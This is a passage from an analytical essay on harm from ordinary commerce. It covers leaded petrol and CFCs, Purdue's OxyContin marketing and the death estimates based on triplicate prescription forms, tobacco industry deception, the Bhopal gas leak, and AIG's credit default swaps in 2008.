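CFCs were easier to restrict than leaded petrol, more because of what their makers could sell instead than because there were few of them. Writers on the Montreal Protocol often give the small number of CFC makers as a reason for its success, since negotiators had few companies to persuade, but even fewer companies made tetraethyl lead. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only a small part of its income, and it had the chemists to develop replacements that would sell at a higher price. It came out in favour of international limits in 1986. The Ethyl Corporation, by contrast, depended on lead. Even in the United States, rules on petrol became much easier to pass once car makers needed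 unleaded fuel for their catalytic converters, because the industry that had invented leaded petrol now had a reason to get rid of it.

The ozone hole was also easy to see in satellite images, and people could grasp the threat of skin cancer. Lead took a few IQ points from each child, a loss that might not show up in a standard examination, according to the paediatrician Philip Landrigan in the NPR story. Chemical companies paid for some ozone research too, but they never controlled the field. NASA, universities and the British Antarctic Survey had their own instruments, whereas for forty years nearly everything known about lead in the general population came from Kehoe's laboratory.

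Geography also helped the CFC phase-out. CFCs released in any country thinned the ozone layer worldwide, so rich countries had a selfish reason to pay poorer ones to stop using them. Lead from petrol mostly stays near the road, so a government that had cleaned up its own country's petrol lost little if another country kept using leaded petrol.

The hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners do not harm ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to cut them too. Angrand and colleagues worry about harmful replacements in petrol as well, because some refiners have replaced lead with manganese, which is also toxic to the nervous system.

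## Opioids and tobacco, harm through sales and marketing

Opioid painkillers and cigarettes mainly harm the customer, whereas leaded petrol and CFCs mostly hurt people who had no part in the sale. The harm from opioids and cigarettes grows with sales. Addiction removes the check that ought to make such products easier to control, which is that people usually stop buying things that hurt them.

The harm comes about in five steps. A company sells a product on which some buyers become dependent. It assures them, or their doctors, that the risk is small. It sets sales targets and rewards the people between the factory and the customer for volume. Regulators judge the product largely by data the company supplies. Finally, buyers remain dependent after the company has corrected the label or withdrawn the product, so the harm can continue for years. Someone who became dependent on a painkiller in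 1999 might die of heroin in 2012, whereas average blood lead in the United States fell in step with the lead in petrol.

### The launch of OxyContin

Opioids are drugs that act on the body like morphine. They relieve severe pain and can produce euphoria, and an overdose can stop breathing. For most of the twentieth century, American doctors reserved strong opioids mainly for surgery, cancer and end-of-life care. In the 1990s, pain specialists argued that this left many other patients in needless pain, and professional bodies began pressing doctors to treat pain more aggressively.

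Purdue Pharma, owned by the Sackler family, launched OxyContin in January 1996. Its active ingredient, oxycodone, was an old drug, but the tablet was new. It held a large dose and released it over 12 hours, although crushing it released the whole dose at once. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines in the United States, approved a label stating that slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug", though no clinical trial had tested this. The FDA official who oversaw the review later took a job at Purdue.

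Purdue centred its campaign on the label's sentence about abuse, according to *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021). It marketed the drug to family doctors whose patients had long-term pain from causes other than cancer, a market that makers of strong opioids had barely touched. To support its claim that "much less than one percent" of patients became addicted, it relied heavily on a letter of about 100 words to a medical journal about hospital patients. Its sales staff concentrated on the doctors who already prescribed the most. Art Van Zee, a doctor in rural Virginia, reported in 2009 that the average Purdue sales representative earned $55,000 in salary and $71,500 in bonuses in 2001. Prescriptions rose from about 317,000 in 1996 to 7.2 million in 2001, the year the FDA removed the sentence about abuse from the label.

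Wholesalers and pharmacies filled the orders. American law requires wholesalers to report suspicious opioid orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). In 2016, Eric Eyre of the *Charleston Gazette-Mail* found that wholesalers had shipped nearly nine million tablets of another opioid, hydrocodone, within two years to a single pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. The pharmacist could defend the sales by citing prescriptions, and the wholesalers could cite orders from a licensed pharmacist.

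The DEA also limits how much of each opioid a company may make in a year. According to the Justice Department's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*, Purdue spent the decade from 2007 marketing its opioids to hundreds of prescribers it had good reason to suspect of supplying people with no medical need. It misled the DEA about its safeguards against this, then used those prescribers' prescriptions to argue for a higher limit. The DEA was relying on Purdue for information, as health officials had relied on the lead industry. Purdue also paid kickbacks to doctors, through a programme of paid talks, and to a supplier of electronic health records.

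### Five states with stricter forms

National death rates can't show how much of the epidemic Purdue caused, because other explanations fit the same years. The pain specialists' campaign affected every opioid. The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton pointed to "deaths of despair", from suicide, drink and drugs, among people whose prospects had worsened. A lawyer for Purdue blamed doctors who wrote improper prescriptions and people who passed the pills on. Alpert and colleagues used old state law to separate Purdue's part from the rest.

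When Purdue launched OxyContin, five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) required doctors to prescribe strong opioids on a special form in triplicate. The doctor kept one copy, the pharmacy another, and the third went to a state monitoring agency. California had introduced its form in 1939 and the others had followed by 1988, so none of these rules was a response to OxyContin. Doctors disliked the paperwork, and disliked the thought of an official reading it even more. Purdue learned this from focus groups in 1995, and its market researchers advised it to promote the drug only to doctors in states without the forms.

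The researchers compared the change in overdose deaths in the five states with the change everywhere else, a method economists call difference-in-differences. It disregards any steady gap between two groups and measures whether they diverged after a particular event. In 2000 the states without the forms received more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person as the five states. They received almost exactly the same amount of hydrocodone, which the forms did not cover, so their doctors were not simply prescribing more painkillers in general.

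Before 1996, the five states had higher overdose death rates than the others, and rates in the two groups followed similar trends. Within a few years of the launch, the five states had lower rates than the others, and the gap kept growing.

| Period | Extra overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people in states without the forms | Increase over the expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
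| 2001 to 2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011 to 2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

Over the whole period, opioids killed an average of 6.98 people per 100,000 each year in the states without the forms. Alpert and colleagues estimated that the rate would have been 3.16 deaths per 100,000, or 45%, lower if those states had started out with the forms.

This could mean that the forms themselves taught doctors caution, and that Purdue's marketing mattered less. We can test this with Indiana and Michigan, which dropped their forms in 1994, two years before the launch. Their overdose deaths then rose almost exactly as they did in states that had never had the forms. All five strict states also dropped theirs by 2004, yet their death rates stayed low. Purdue kept sending its sales staff to doctors who already prescribed a lot, so a state it had passed over in 1996 continued to get less attention.

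Because only five states were strict, their slow growth could have been due to chance, but the researchers found no other set of five states with such slow growth in all three periods. Four of the five are among the largest states in the country, but the gap was even wider when they compared those four with Florida, Pennsylvania, Ohio and Michigan. Suicides and deaths from alcoholic liver disease did not diverge in the same way, although the despair theory predicts that they would.

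The evidence on marketing is the weak point. Nobody has published Purdue's early spending state by state, so the researchers relied on its internal plans and on payments to doctors from 2013 to 2016. Those payments were 44 to 71% higher per person in the states without the forms. The forms also discouraged both doctors and salesmen, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The 45% is therefore best read as the effect of launching OxyContin with a full sales campaign, compared with launching it against resistance. It includes deaths from other firms' oxycodone, which Purdue's message helped to sell, and from illegal drugs that people took up later.

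Alpert and colleagues also extrapolated to a country without OxyContin, and attributed 79% of the rise in the overdose death rate since 1996 to the drug. That estimate is less certain, since even the strict states had some OxyContin. Neither figure accounts for the pain the drug relieved.

### Heroin and fentanyl

In 2010 Purdue replaced the original tablet with one that was hard to crush. This made the pill less useful to people who were addicted to it, but it didn't cure them, and many turned to heroin. Heroin deaths then grew fastest in the states where people had misused OxyContin most. From about 2013 traffickers began mixing heroin with fentanyl, a synthetic opioid roughly 50 times as strong, and later sold fentanyl in its place or pressed it into fake painkillers. Deaths involving synthetic opioids went from 3,105 in 2013 to 72,776 ten years later, by the count in USAFacts' *Are fentanyl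 overdose deaths rising in the US?*

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts about 806,000 opioid overdose deaths between 1999 and 2023. CDC's *Drug Overdoses* reports another 54,045 in 2024, and its *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports a provisional 44,564 in 2025. The total is about 905,000.

Deaths from all drugs fell from 105,007 in 2023 to 79,384 in 2024, and CDC (2026) predicted 67,798 for the 12 months to March 2026. But the decline has slowed and is uneven. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, counted 430 counties where deaths had risen. Several are in the West, where powdered fentanyl has been replacing fake pills. The CDC report *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations* (2026) used urine tests from people in treatment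 to follow the change. Fentanyl concentrations in the West fell by 59% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268%, to about 50% above their early 2023 level.

### Which column fentanyl belongs in

A fentanyl dealer wants money and would earn at least as much if the drug were harmless, since customers who die stop buying. Under the sorting rule, these deaths therefore belong to ordinary commerce. Unlike someone who releases a nerve agent to kill people, a dealer profits even if every customer survives. Many people would still reject this classification. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order designating illicit fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction, which would make its sellers attackers.

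A better objection to classifying fentanyl under commerce is that traffickers, though they seek profit as firms do, respond to control much as attackers do. Firms and attackers are separated in the first place because they call for different remedies. No inspector checks a trafficker's doses, and no agency can order a recall when a stronger powder reaches Arizona. It makes sense to keep fentanyl under commerce but list it separately, and to estimate separately how many deaths to attribute to lawful firms.

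That number depends heavily on the method. CDC attributed nearly 645,000 deaths to opioids of all kinds from 1999 to 2021, and nearly 280,000 of them involved prescription opioids. Anson's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Down Significantly* reports 10,851 deaths involving the main prescription types in 2024. The third row below adds 45% of the remaining deaths, an estimate from the prescription-form study.

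| Deaths charged to lawful firms | 1999 to 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All opioid deaths | 645,000 (100%) | 54,045 (100%) |
| Only deaths involving prescription opioids | 280,000 (43%) | 10,851 (20%) |
| Prescription deaths plus 45% of the rest | 444,000 (69%) | 30,300 (56%) |

The first row attributes every heroin and fentanyl death to Purdue or its competitors, which overstates their responsibility. Americans used heroin long before OxyContin, and Estonia had a fentanyl epidemic in the 2000s without any such sales campaign. The second row understates the firms' responsibility because it excludes deaths among patients who switched from their products to heroin. Many of the people it does count had also taken fentanyl, so it doesn't measure deaths from the firms' products alone.

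The third row takes the right approach, but its 45% comes from an estimate that covers only states without the forms, which have about two-thirds of the population, and stops in 2017. The figure may be too low for the early fentanyl years, when, according to the study, exposure had more than doubled opioid deaths in those states. It is probably too high for people who first took an opioid in 2022, from a street dealer. For the whole period, half to two-thirds seems a fair range for the lawful share. Even the lowest total, 280,000, is far above the working threshold of 1,000 deaths.

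### What Purdue paid

Purdue pleaded guilty to federal crimes twice, in 2007 for misleading claims about OxyContin and in 2020 for kickbacks and deceiving the DEA. It filed for bankruptcy in 2019 because of thousands of lawsuits. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a first settlement 5–4 because it would have protected the Sacklers from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to it.

On 28 April 2026 a judge sentenced Purdue Pharma to a fine of 3.544 billion dollars and a forfeiture of 2 billion dollars. Most of that total is nominal. The government agreed to accept 225 million dollars of the forfeiture and credit the rest to other claims in the bankruptcy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Purdue Pharma's $5.5 Billion Criminal Plea Deal Approved by Judge*.

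The civil settlement took effect three days later. Creditors, mainly state and local governments, will get about 7.4 billion dollars, of which the Sacklers are paying between 6.5 and 7 billion. Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, an account by Purdue's lawyers, puts the share for individual victims at up to 865 million. Purdue no longer exists. A new company, Knoa Pharma, makes its drugs but is not allowed to market opioids. The Sacklers are permanently barred from selling opioids in the United States. OPB's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve after judge approves its criminal sentence* (2026) reports that the family took about 10.7 billion dollars out of Purdue between 2008 and 2018, nearly half of which the family says went to taxes. The Sacklers will therefore pay more than they say they kept from those years, though not necessarily more than they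 made from the drug.

Other drugmakers, wholesalers, pharmacy chains and the consulting firm McKinsey, which advised Purdue on sales, have also settled. Pattani (2026), in *Dubious Buys Raise Alarm Over Local Control of Opioid Cash*, expects the total to reach about 60 billion dollars over nearly two decades. State and local governments spent about 3.7 billion dollars of settlement money in 2025, including large amounts on addiction treatment and recovery housing and 36,200 dollars on a pickleball court in West Virginia. If each death is valued at 10 million dollars, 60 billion dollars would cover 6,000 of the at least 280,000 deaths. Penalties of that size, imposed twenty years after the sales, are a weak deterrent.

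### Tobacco

Cigarettes have killed far more people than opioids. WHO estimates that tobacco killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century and now kills more than 7 million a year, including about 1.6 million non-smokers exposed to second-hand smoke. At that rate, tobacco kills as many people every seven weeks as opioids have killed in the United States since 1999.

These are estimates of excess deaths, like the figures for lead, but the evidence is much stronger. Richard Doll and his colleagues followed more than 34,000 male British doctors for fifty years from 1951. The men had similar incomes and education, so differences in poverty distort the results much less than in the lead studies. Those who kept smoking died about ten years younger on average than those who had never smoked, while those who quit at 30 lived almost as long as those who had never smoked. The historian Robert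 Proctor calculated in 2012 that roughly one person dies for every million cigarettes smoked. At a profit of about a cent per cigarette, a manufacturer earns some 10,000 dollars per death.

American and British studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950. In December 1953 the heads of the main American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired a public relations firm. The next month they published a statement in more than 400 newspapers, denying that anyone had proved the link and promising to pay for research. A chemist at R.J. Reynolds had already reviewed the published studies in 1953 and concluded that they tended to confirm the link. In 1963 the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson wrote in a private memo that nicotine is addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that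 they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

From the 1960s the companies also reassured smokers by selling "light" cigarettes, which had tiny holes in the filter that let in air. These cigarettes scored low on the US government's tar test because the smoking machine used for the test took the same small puff every time. People who wanted their usual dose of nicotine puffed harder or covered the holes with their fingers, and got about as much tar as before. Company scientists understood this while the companies were advertising light cigarettes.

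In 1999 the US government sued the major tobacco manufacturers under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a 1970 law that Congress aimed mainly at the Mafia. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about disease, addiction, light cigarettes, second-hand smoke and their marketing to teenagers. She wrote that they had sold a lethal product "with a single-minded focus on their financial success".

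The case was civil, so nobody risked prison. The government had sought 280 billion dollars of the companies' past profits, but an appeals court had already ruled that the law did not allow it. Kessler ordered the companies to drop words such as "light" and to publish corrections. After eleven years of appeals and argument over the wording, the corrections began to appear in newspapers and on television in November 2017. By then smoking had been declining for half a century. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and about 10% do now.

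### Whether fraud changes the column

Purdue has been convicted of crimes, and a court found the cigarette companies liable for racketeering. By the 1960s at the latest, the cigarette makers were on the second rung of the ladder of intent, because they could be practically certain that many of their customers would die. The rule still classifies them as ordinary commerce, though there is a serious case against doing so.

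The case for treating these companies as malicious actors begins with whether their plans would still have worked if nobody got hurt. A cigarette company would gladly have sold a cigarette that killed nobody, but not one that addicted nobody. Judge Kessler found that the companies designed their products to deliver enough nicotine to create and sustain addiction. If addiction is itself an injury, then injury was the means to the profit, as it is for a gang that locks a hospital's computers for ransom. The companies also worked around obstacles as attackers do. Cigarette makers designed a cigarette that gave misleadingly low readings on the government's testing machine, and Purdue turned the DEA's own quota system to its advantage, so a regulator who expects only carelessness from such firms will fail to control them.

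The case for classing tobacco companies as ordinary commerce rather than malicious actors is that addiction alone would not have been a catastrophe. Nicotine gum can keep people dependent for years with little disease. The tar and gases in smoke cause most of the deaths, and the companies' business plan did not depend on them. The companies also responded to pressure in a way that poisoners do not. Taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws cut American smoking by three-quarters while the same companies stayed in business.

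Sorting by court judgments would give odd results too. China's state tobacco monopoly sells more than two-fifths of the world's cigarettes, and no court has found it guilty of racketeering. Its customers' deaths would count as harm from ordinary commerce, while identical deaths among Marlboro smokers would count as harm from malicious actors. Much of the harm would also have happened without the companies' lies. More than a billion people still use tobacco, most of them in countries that require health warnings on the packet.

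The second case is stronger for counting causes, because the deaths were never the aim and because deaths from the same cigarette should be classified the same way wherever somebody smokes it. The first is a good guide to enforcement, since regulators facing a firm like Purdue need some of the suspicion they would bring to an attacker. Opioid and tobacco deaths therefore stay under ordinary commerce, with a mark for proven fraud so that anyone who disagrees can move them. Moving them would matter a great deal, because tobacco alone accounts for enough deaths to decide which column is larger.

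## Bhopal and financial derivatives, sudden failures of commercial systems

Leaded petrol, painkillers and cigarettes did their damage gradually, for as long as they were on sale, but other commercial harms came suddenly. On a December night in 1984, gas from a pesticide factory killed thousands of people in the Indian city of Bhopal. In September 2008, during the worst weeks of a crisis that cost the world trillions of dollars, the American insurer AIG ran out of cash within days because of financial contracts it had sold.

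Both disasters grew out of savings on safety. Suppose a haulier runs three lorries in convoy, 50 metres apart. If the drivers close the gap to 10 metres, the two behind save fuel in the slipstream. The convoy arrives safely, so the haulier makes 10 metres the rule, and the next year somebody suggests 8. The savings appear in the accounts every month, but the added risk isn't recorded anywhere. Then a dog runs into the road, the first driver brakes, and the two behind crash before they can react.

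Safe trips are weak evidence that the shorter gap is safe. If the first driver has to brake hard once in every 1,000 trips, the convoy has a 61% chance of finishing its first 500 trips without a crash, which would make the people who argued for 50 metres seem wrong.

### Perrow's two conditions

The sociologist Charles Perrow began studying such failures after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and published the book *Normal Accidents* in 1984. His later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, describes two conditions that make a system prone to these failures.

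In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot easily follow. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in the first can cause a puzzling reading in the second. On an assembly line, by contrast, a breakdown in the middle delays the later steps in a predictable way.

In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly on the last, in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, since everyone understands what happens when it breaks. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another lecturer can take the class if one falls ill. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so two or three small faults can combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone works out what is wrong. At Three Mile Island four things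 failed, and the operators could have dealt with any one of them alone. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even though they are rare.

Bhopal was not a normal accident by this definition, although people often cite it as one. A normal accident can happen even when everyone tries hard to be safe. At Bhopal, according to Perrow, designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) wrote that complexity and coupling contributed to the disaster but that management failures caused it.

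Perrow gives three reasons why companies fail to prevent avoidable accidents. Managers are under pressure to produce. Investigators tend to blame the operators, which spares the company an expensive redesign. And the harm is often an externality that falls on the public. In one of Perrow's examples, a large reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers) found that it earned more by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring property well. It hired more currency traders, cut the number of property inspectors and insured riskier buildings to bring in more premiums. The trading profits more than covered the extra claims, while the public suffered more fires and explosions.

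### The plant at Bhopal

Union Carbide, an American chemical company, owned 50.9% of the Indian subsidiary that ran the Bhopal plant. According to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005), the site was zoned for light industry, and at first the plant only mixed pesticide from imported ingredients. Competition then pushed the company to make the ingredients there too. One of them was methyl isocyanate (MIC), a liquid that evaporates easily, attacks the lungs and eyes, and reacts violently with water. Union Carbide kept about 40 tons of MIC in one tank, although large German and Japanese chemical companies would not store it in big tanks, according to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*.

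In the early 1980s, crop failures left Indian farmers in debt, and they bought less pesticide. By 1984 the Bhopal plant was running at a quarter of its capacity and losing money. In July its managers received orders to close it and prepare it for sale, but no buyer came forward. The company had already cut staff, pay, training and maintenance. The state government knew about the safety problems but feared losing a large employer.

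Four safeguards should have stood between the tank and the city.

| Safeguard | What it was for | On the night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keeping the MIC cold, so that any reaction would be slow | Staff had drained the coolant to use elsewhere in the plant |
| Scrubber | Neutralising gas before it escaped | Off for three weeks |
| Flare | Burning off escaping gas | Out of action for three months |
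| Water jets | Knocking gas out of the air | Could not reach the top of the stack |

The scrubber and the flare were also too small for a leak of this size, so switching them on would not have been enough. Refrigeration mattered most, because it would have slowed the reaction and given people time to act.

At about 11 p.m. on 2 December 1984, an operator noticed a small leak and rising pressure in the tank. About a ton of water had got in and was heating the MIC. At around 1 a.m. a safety valve gave way, and gas poured out for about 90 minutes. The gas was heavier than air, so it spread along the ground as a fog. *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1* reports that later modeling gave concentrations above 25 parts per million in the worst areas. The American limit for a working day is 0.02 parts per million.

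Most of the people who died immediately lived in a poor settlement beside the plant, in flimsy houses that let the gas in. Many woke up choking and ran, which made them breathe harder. Lying on the floor with a wet cloth over the face would have protected them, but nobody had told them. Hospital staff did not know what the gas was or how to treat its victims. Union Carbide first recommended sodium thiosulphate, an antidote to cyanide, then withdrew the advice. Doctors still disagree about whether the cloud contained cyanide.

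Large leaks usually kill far fewer people than the one at Bhopal did. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in America over 20 years that could have been as deadly. In each case some condition for disaster was missing, such as wind blowing toward people or a crowd asleep nearby. In 1985 another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia, leaked a somewhat less toxic gas and sent about 100 people to hospital. Federal inspectors had recently declared the plant very safe, but when they returned after the leak they called it an accident waiting to happen.

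### Counting the dead

The counts differ because the people who made them stopped at different dates and asked for different proof.

| Deaths | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 3,800 | Immediate deaths, the most widely used early estimate |
| 5,479 | The official toll now |
| Up to 10,000 | The first three days, by independent estimates |
| 15,310 | Deaths for which families had received compensation by October 2003 |
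| More than 22,000 | All deaths from the leak so far, by independent estimates |

The New Indian Express' *42 years on, Bhopal gas tragedy survivors seek justice* (2026) gives a minimum death toll of 5,479. This total comes from the claims process and covers deaths that officials accepted as caused by the gas. The government paid compensation for nearly three times as many deaths, but most of the other families got smaller sums because they could not prove the cause. Proof was hard to find because families had buried or cremated their dead within hours, often without a certificate, and hundreds of thousands of people had fled the city.

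The independent estimate for the first three days relies on indirect evidence, such as the number of burial shrouds that shops sold and the memories of people who carried the bodies. For later years, researchers compare death rates among people who breathed the gas and people who did not. Amnesty International's *Bhopal* (2024) puts the total death toll at more than 22,000 and reports that people are still dying.

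A rough calculation suggests that this total is possible. The state government counted more than 570,000 people exposed to harmful levels of gas. At an ordinary death rate of 8 per 1,000, about 4,600 of them would die each year. Amnesty cites a 2018 study that found death rates 28% higher among people who had been exposed. If that applied to everyone counted, there would be about 1,300 extra deaths a year, or 22,000 over 17 years. But most of the 570,000 breathed much less gas than the people near the plant, so this estimate is probably too high. The true total is likely between 10,000 and 25,000, and even the lowest count is nearly four times the working threshold for a catastrophe.

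### The sabotage claim

For most of the time since the Bhopal leak, Union Carbide has blamed a saboteur. In March 1985 its officials suggested that someone might have pumped the water in deliberately, though the chairman, Warren Anderson, said they had not used the word "sabotage" (Los Angeles Times, *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*). Some people at the company in the United States blamed Sikh terrorists. By December 1986, when it replied to the Indian government's lawsuit, the company was blaming disgruntled employees (Los Angeles Times, 1986). If the leak were sabotage, the deaths would count as deliberate misuse, and the company might have owed less.

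Consultants for Union Carbide set out the fullest version of the sabotage theory in 1988. They proposed that an angry worker had attached a hose to the tank, probably meaning only to spoil the chemical. They cited a missing pressure gauge, altered logbooks and a witness who remembered a hose. They also argued that water from the pipes workers were washing that evening could not have reached the tank, because it would have had to pass through several closed valves and a long run of pipe. The valve argument is the strongest part of their case, and even some plant staff could think of no other explanation.

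But the evidence for sabotage is thin. *Bhopal sabotage still considered possibility*, a newspaper report published a year after the leak, quoted the works manager as saying there was "no direct evidence" of sabotage, and reported that he saw no reason to suspect a Sikh terrorist. Indian government scientists concluded that the washing water had got through leaking valves because workers had not taken the normal precaution of blocking the pipe with a metal disc. The company's witnesses gave their accounts long after the leak, to people working for the company. The company never accused the worker in court, where he could have answered.

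The chief Indian investigator, Srinivasa Varadarajan, also objected that the plant's safety manuals did not mention the danger of mixing water with stored MIC, and asked why a saboteur would know more than the company's own engineers (Los Angeles Times, *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians*). This counts against the theory that a saboteur planned to kill people, but less against the theory that a worker only wanted to ruin a batch.

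Sabotage also would not explain the number of deaths. Water could have entered the tank in several ways, and a careful company would have planned for all of them, including sabotage by a resentful employee. Bhopal is classed here as a failure of ordinary commerce because the company itself had turned off the refrigeration and the scrubber and had put the tank beside a crowded settlement.

### The settlement and the waste

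In 1986 the Indian government sued Union Carbide for 3.3 billion dollars over the Bhopal disaster. Three years later it settled for 470 million without consulting the survivors. The two sides based the sum partly on 3,000 deaths and 102,000 permanent disabilities. Union Carbide's shares rose 7% after the settlement was announced. By 2003 families of the dead had received 2,200 dollars on average. At 10 million dollars per death, the settlement would have covered 47 deaths.

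The government asked the Supreme Court in 2010 to reopen the settlement, and the court refused in March 2023. Also in 2010, a court convicted the Indian subsidiary and seven of its Indian officials of causing death by negligence. It sentenced the officials to two years, but they appealed and none has served any time. The Free Press Journal reported in *Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (2026) that on 18 November 2026 the state's High Court ordered a decision within 30 days on their appeal, which had been pending for 15 years.

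Anderson was arrested in Bhopal days after the leak, left India on bail and never returned to face trial. Dow Chemical bought Union Carbide in 2001 and says it never owned or ran the plant. It now argues that Indian courts have no power to try it, and the next hearing is on 20 January 2027, according to *BGIA challenges Dow Chemical's jurisdiction plea in Bhopal gas tragedy case* (IANS, 2026).

Much of the factory's waste was still there after most of the lawsuits had ended. In January 2025 the authorities moved 337 tonnes of it to an incinerator at Pithampur, in the same state, which finished burning it that June. The Free Press Journal reported on 2 December 2026 that about 900 tonnes of ash remained in storage. Campaigners say the ash contains a lot of mercury, although an official report in 2025 found none. The High Court is considering a newer report. Other waste is still buried in and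 around the factory, where it has polluted the groundwater.

### Credit default swaps

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a farmer's agreement in March to sell wheat in September at a fixed price. The buyer gains if the price of wheat rises and loses if it falls, while the farmer can plan his year. Most derivatives are useful in this way.

A credit default swap works like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller promises to cover the loss if the borrower doesn't repay. But the buyer need not own the loan, so many people can insure the same one. Sellers of swaps in the early 2000s also often kept no reserves to pay claims, as ordinary insurers must, and a law that Congress passed in 2000 largely prevented regulators from requiring them to.

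Many swaps required the seller to hand over cash, called collateral, whenever the insured bonds fell in price. This protected the buyer but gave the seller a reason to sell assets at the worst time.

Suppose a firm insures 100 million dollars' worth of mortgage bonds for 200,000 dollars a year. It has 5 million dollars in cash and owns bonds of the same kind with a face value of 20 million. When the price falls from 100 to 95, it must hand over 5 million dollars, all its cash. When the price falls to 92, it owes 3 million more and has to sell some of its own bonds. These sales lower the price further, so it owes still more. Each million dollars of sales might lower the price by half a point in a busy market and by a whole point in a thin one.

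| Round | Busy market: cash due | Price after sale | Thin market: cash due | Price after sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 million | 90.50 | 3 million | 89 |
| 2 | 1.50 million | 89.75 | 3 million | 86 |
| 3 | 0.75 million | 89.38 | 3 million | 83 |
| 4 | 0.38 million | 89.19 | 3 million | 80 |

In the busy market the demands shrink and the price settles at 89. In the thin market they never shrink, and the firm runs out of bonds in the sixth round, although every homeowner may still be paying his mortgage. If k is the further fall that each one-point fall causes, then:

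total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − k)

In the busy market k is 0.5, so a 3-point fall grows to 6 points. The total fall grows without limit as k approaches 1. k also depends on how much insurance the firm has sold. If it had insured 200 million dollars' worth of bonds, each point would cost it 2 million, k would be 1, and the firm would fail even in the busy market. This is tight coupling in Perrow's sense, because each demand sets off the next within days and nobody has time to find another source of cash.

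### AIG in September 2008

AIG sold its swaps through a small unit called AIG Financial Products. By 2007 the unit had insured about $79 billion of securities based on home loans, many of them to borrowers with poor credit. It charged roughly 12 cents a year for every $100 insured, or about $95 million a year, because the securities had top credit ratings and the unit did not expect to pay any claims. In August 2007 the unit's head, Joseph Cassano, told investors that he could not see a realistic chance of "losing one dollar in any of those transactions".

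Cassano was thinking about defaults, but AIG also had to hand over cash if the securities fell in price or if rating agencies downgraded AIG itself. The unit's models left out both risks, and several senior executives later told investigators they hadn't known about these terms until Goldman Sachs demanded $1.8 billion in July 2007. The two companies argued for months over what the securities were worth because hardly anyone was trading them.

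By the summer of 2008 AIG had handed over more than 16 billion dollars. On 15 September, the day the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, the rating agencies downgraded AIG, and it owed about 13 billion more. Another part of the company had lent out securities and invested the cash in mortgage bonds, and now its customers wanted the cash back. AIG had about a trillion dollars in assets, but most belonged to insurance subsidiaries and could not be used to meet these demands. On 16 September the US Federal Reserve offered AIG up to 85 billion dollars in return for nearly 80% of the company.

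The government eventually committed up to 182 billion dollars to support AIG. Much of the money went to pay in full the banks that had bought AIG's insurance. By the end of 2012 the government had sold its last shares and reported a profit of about 23 billion dollars. Taxpayers therefore didn't lose money on the rescue, and the damage from the crisis was in lost jobs and output.

### How much derivatives contributed

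Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009 to explain the crisis. Its ten members split along party lines, and in January 2011 the six appointed by Democrats concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that derivatives had contributed significantly to it in three ways. Credit default swaps reassured investors who bought mortgage securities, which kept money flowing into bad loans. They also allowed banks to create securities that were bets on other securities, so one bad loan could cause losses several times over. And when house prices fell, nobody knew which companies owed what to whom, so lenders stopped trusting all of them. The majority blamed AIG for selling swaps without setting aside reserves or buying protection of its own.

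Three of the four Republicans, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, gave derivatives a smaller role. They traced the crisis to a worldwide glut of cheap credit and a housing bubble, which also appeared in countries with different financial rules. In their view, many firms failed together because they had all made the same bet on housing. They agreed that fear that one firm's failure would drag down others was an essential cause, and they counted AIG as an example.

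The fourth Republican, Peter Wallison, blamed the government for encouraging loans to people who could not afford them. He wrote that the commission had found no evidence that swaps spread the crisis from firm to firm, and that AIG was the only company known to have failed because of them. Lehman's bankruptcy supports him to some extent. Investors had feared huge losses on swaps that insured Lehman's debts, but when the market settled about 72 billion dollars of them that October, firms had to pay only about 5 billion, because most had bought about as much protection as they had sold.

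Lehman's swaps are a poor guide to AIG's, though. AIG had sold a great deal of protection and bought very little, so its losses would not have cancelled out. No one knows how far those losses would have spread, because the government covered them. The evidence fits the view that bad mortgages caused the crisis and derivatives made it larger and faster.

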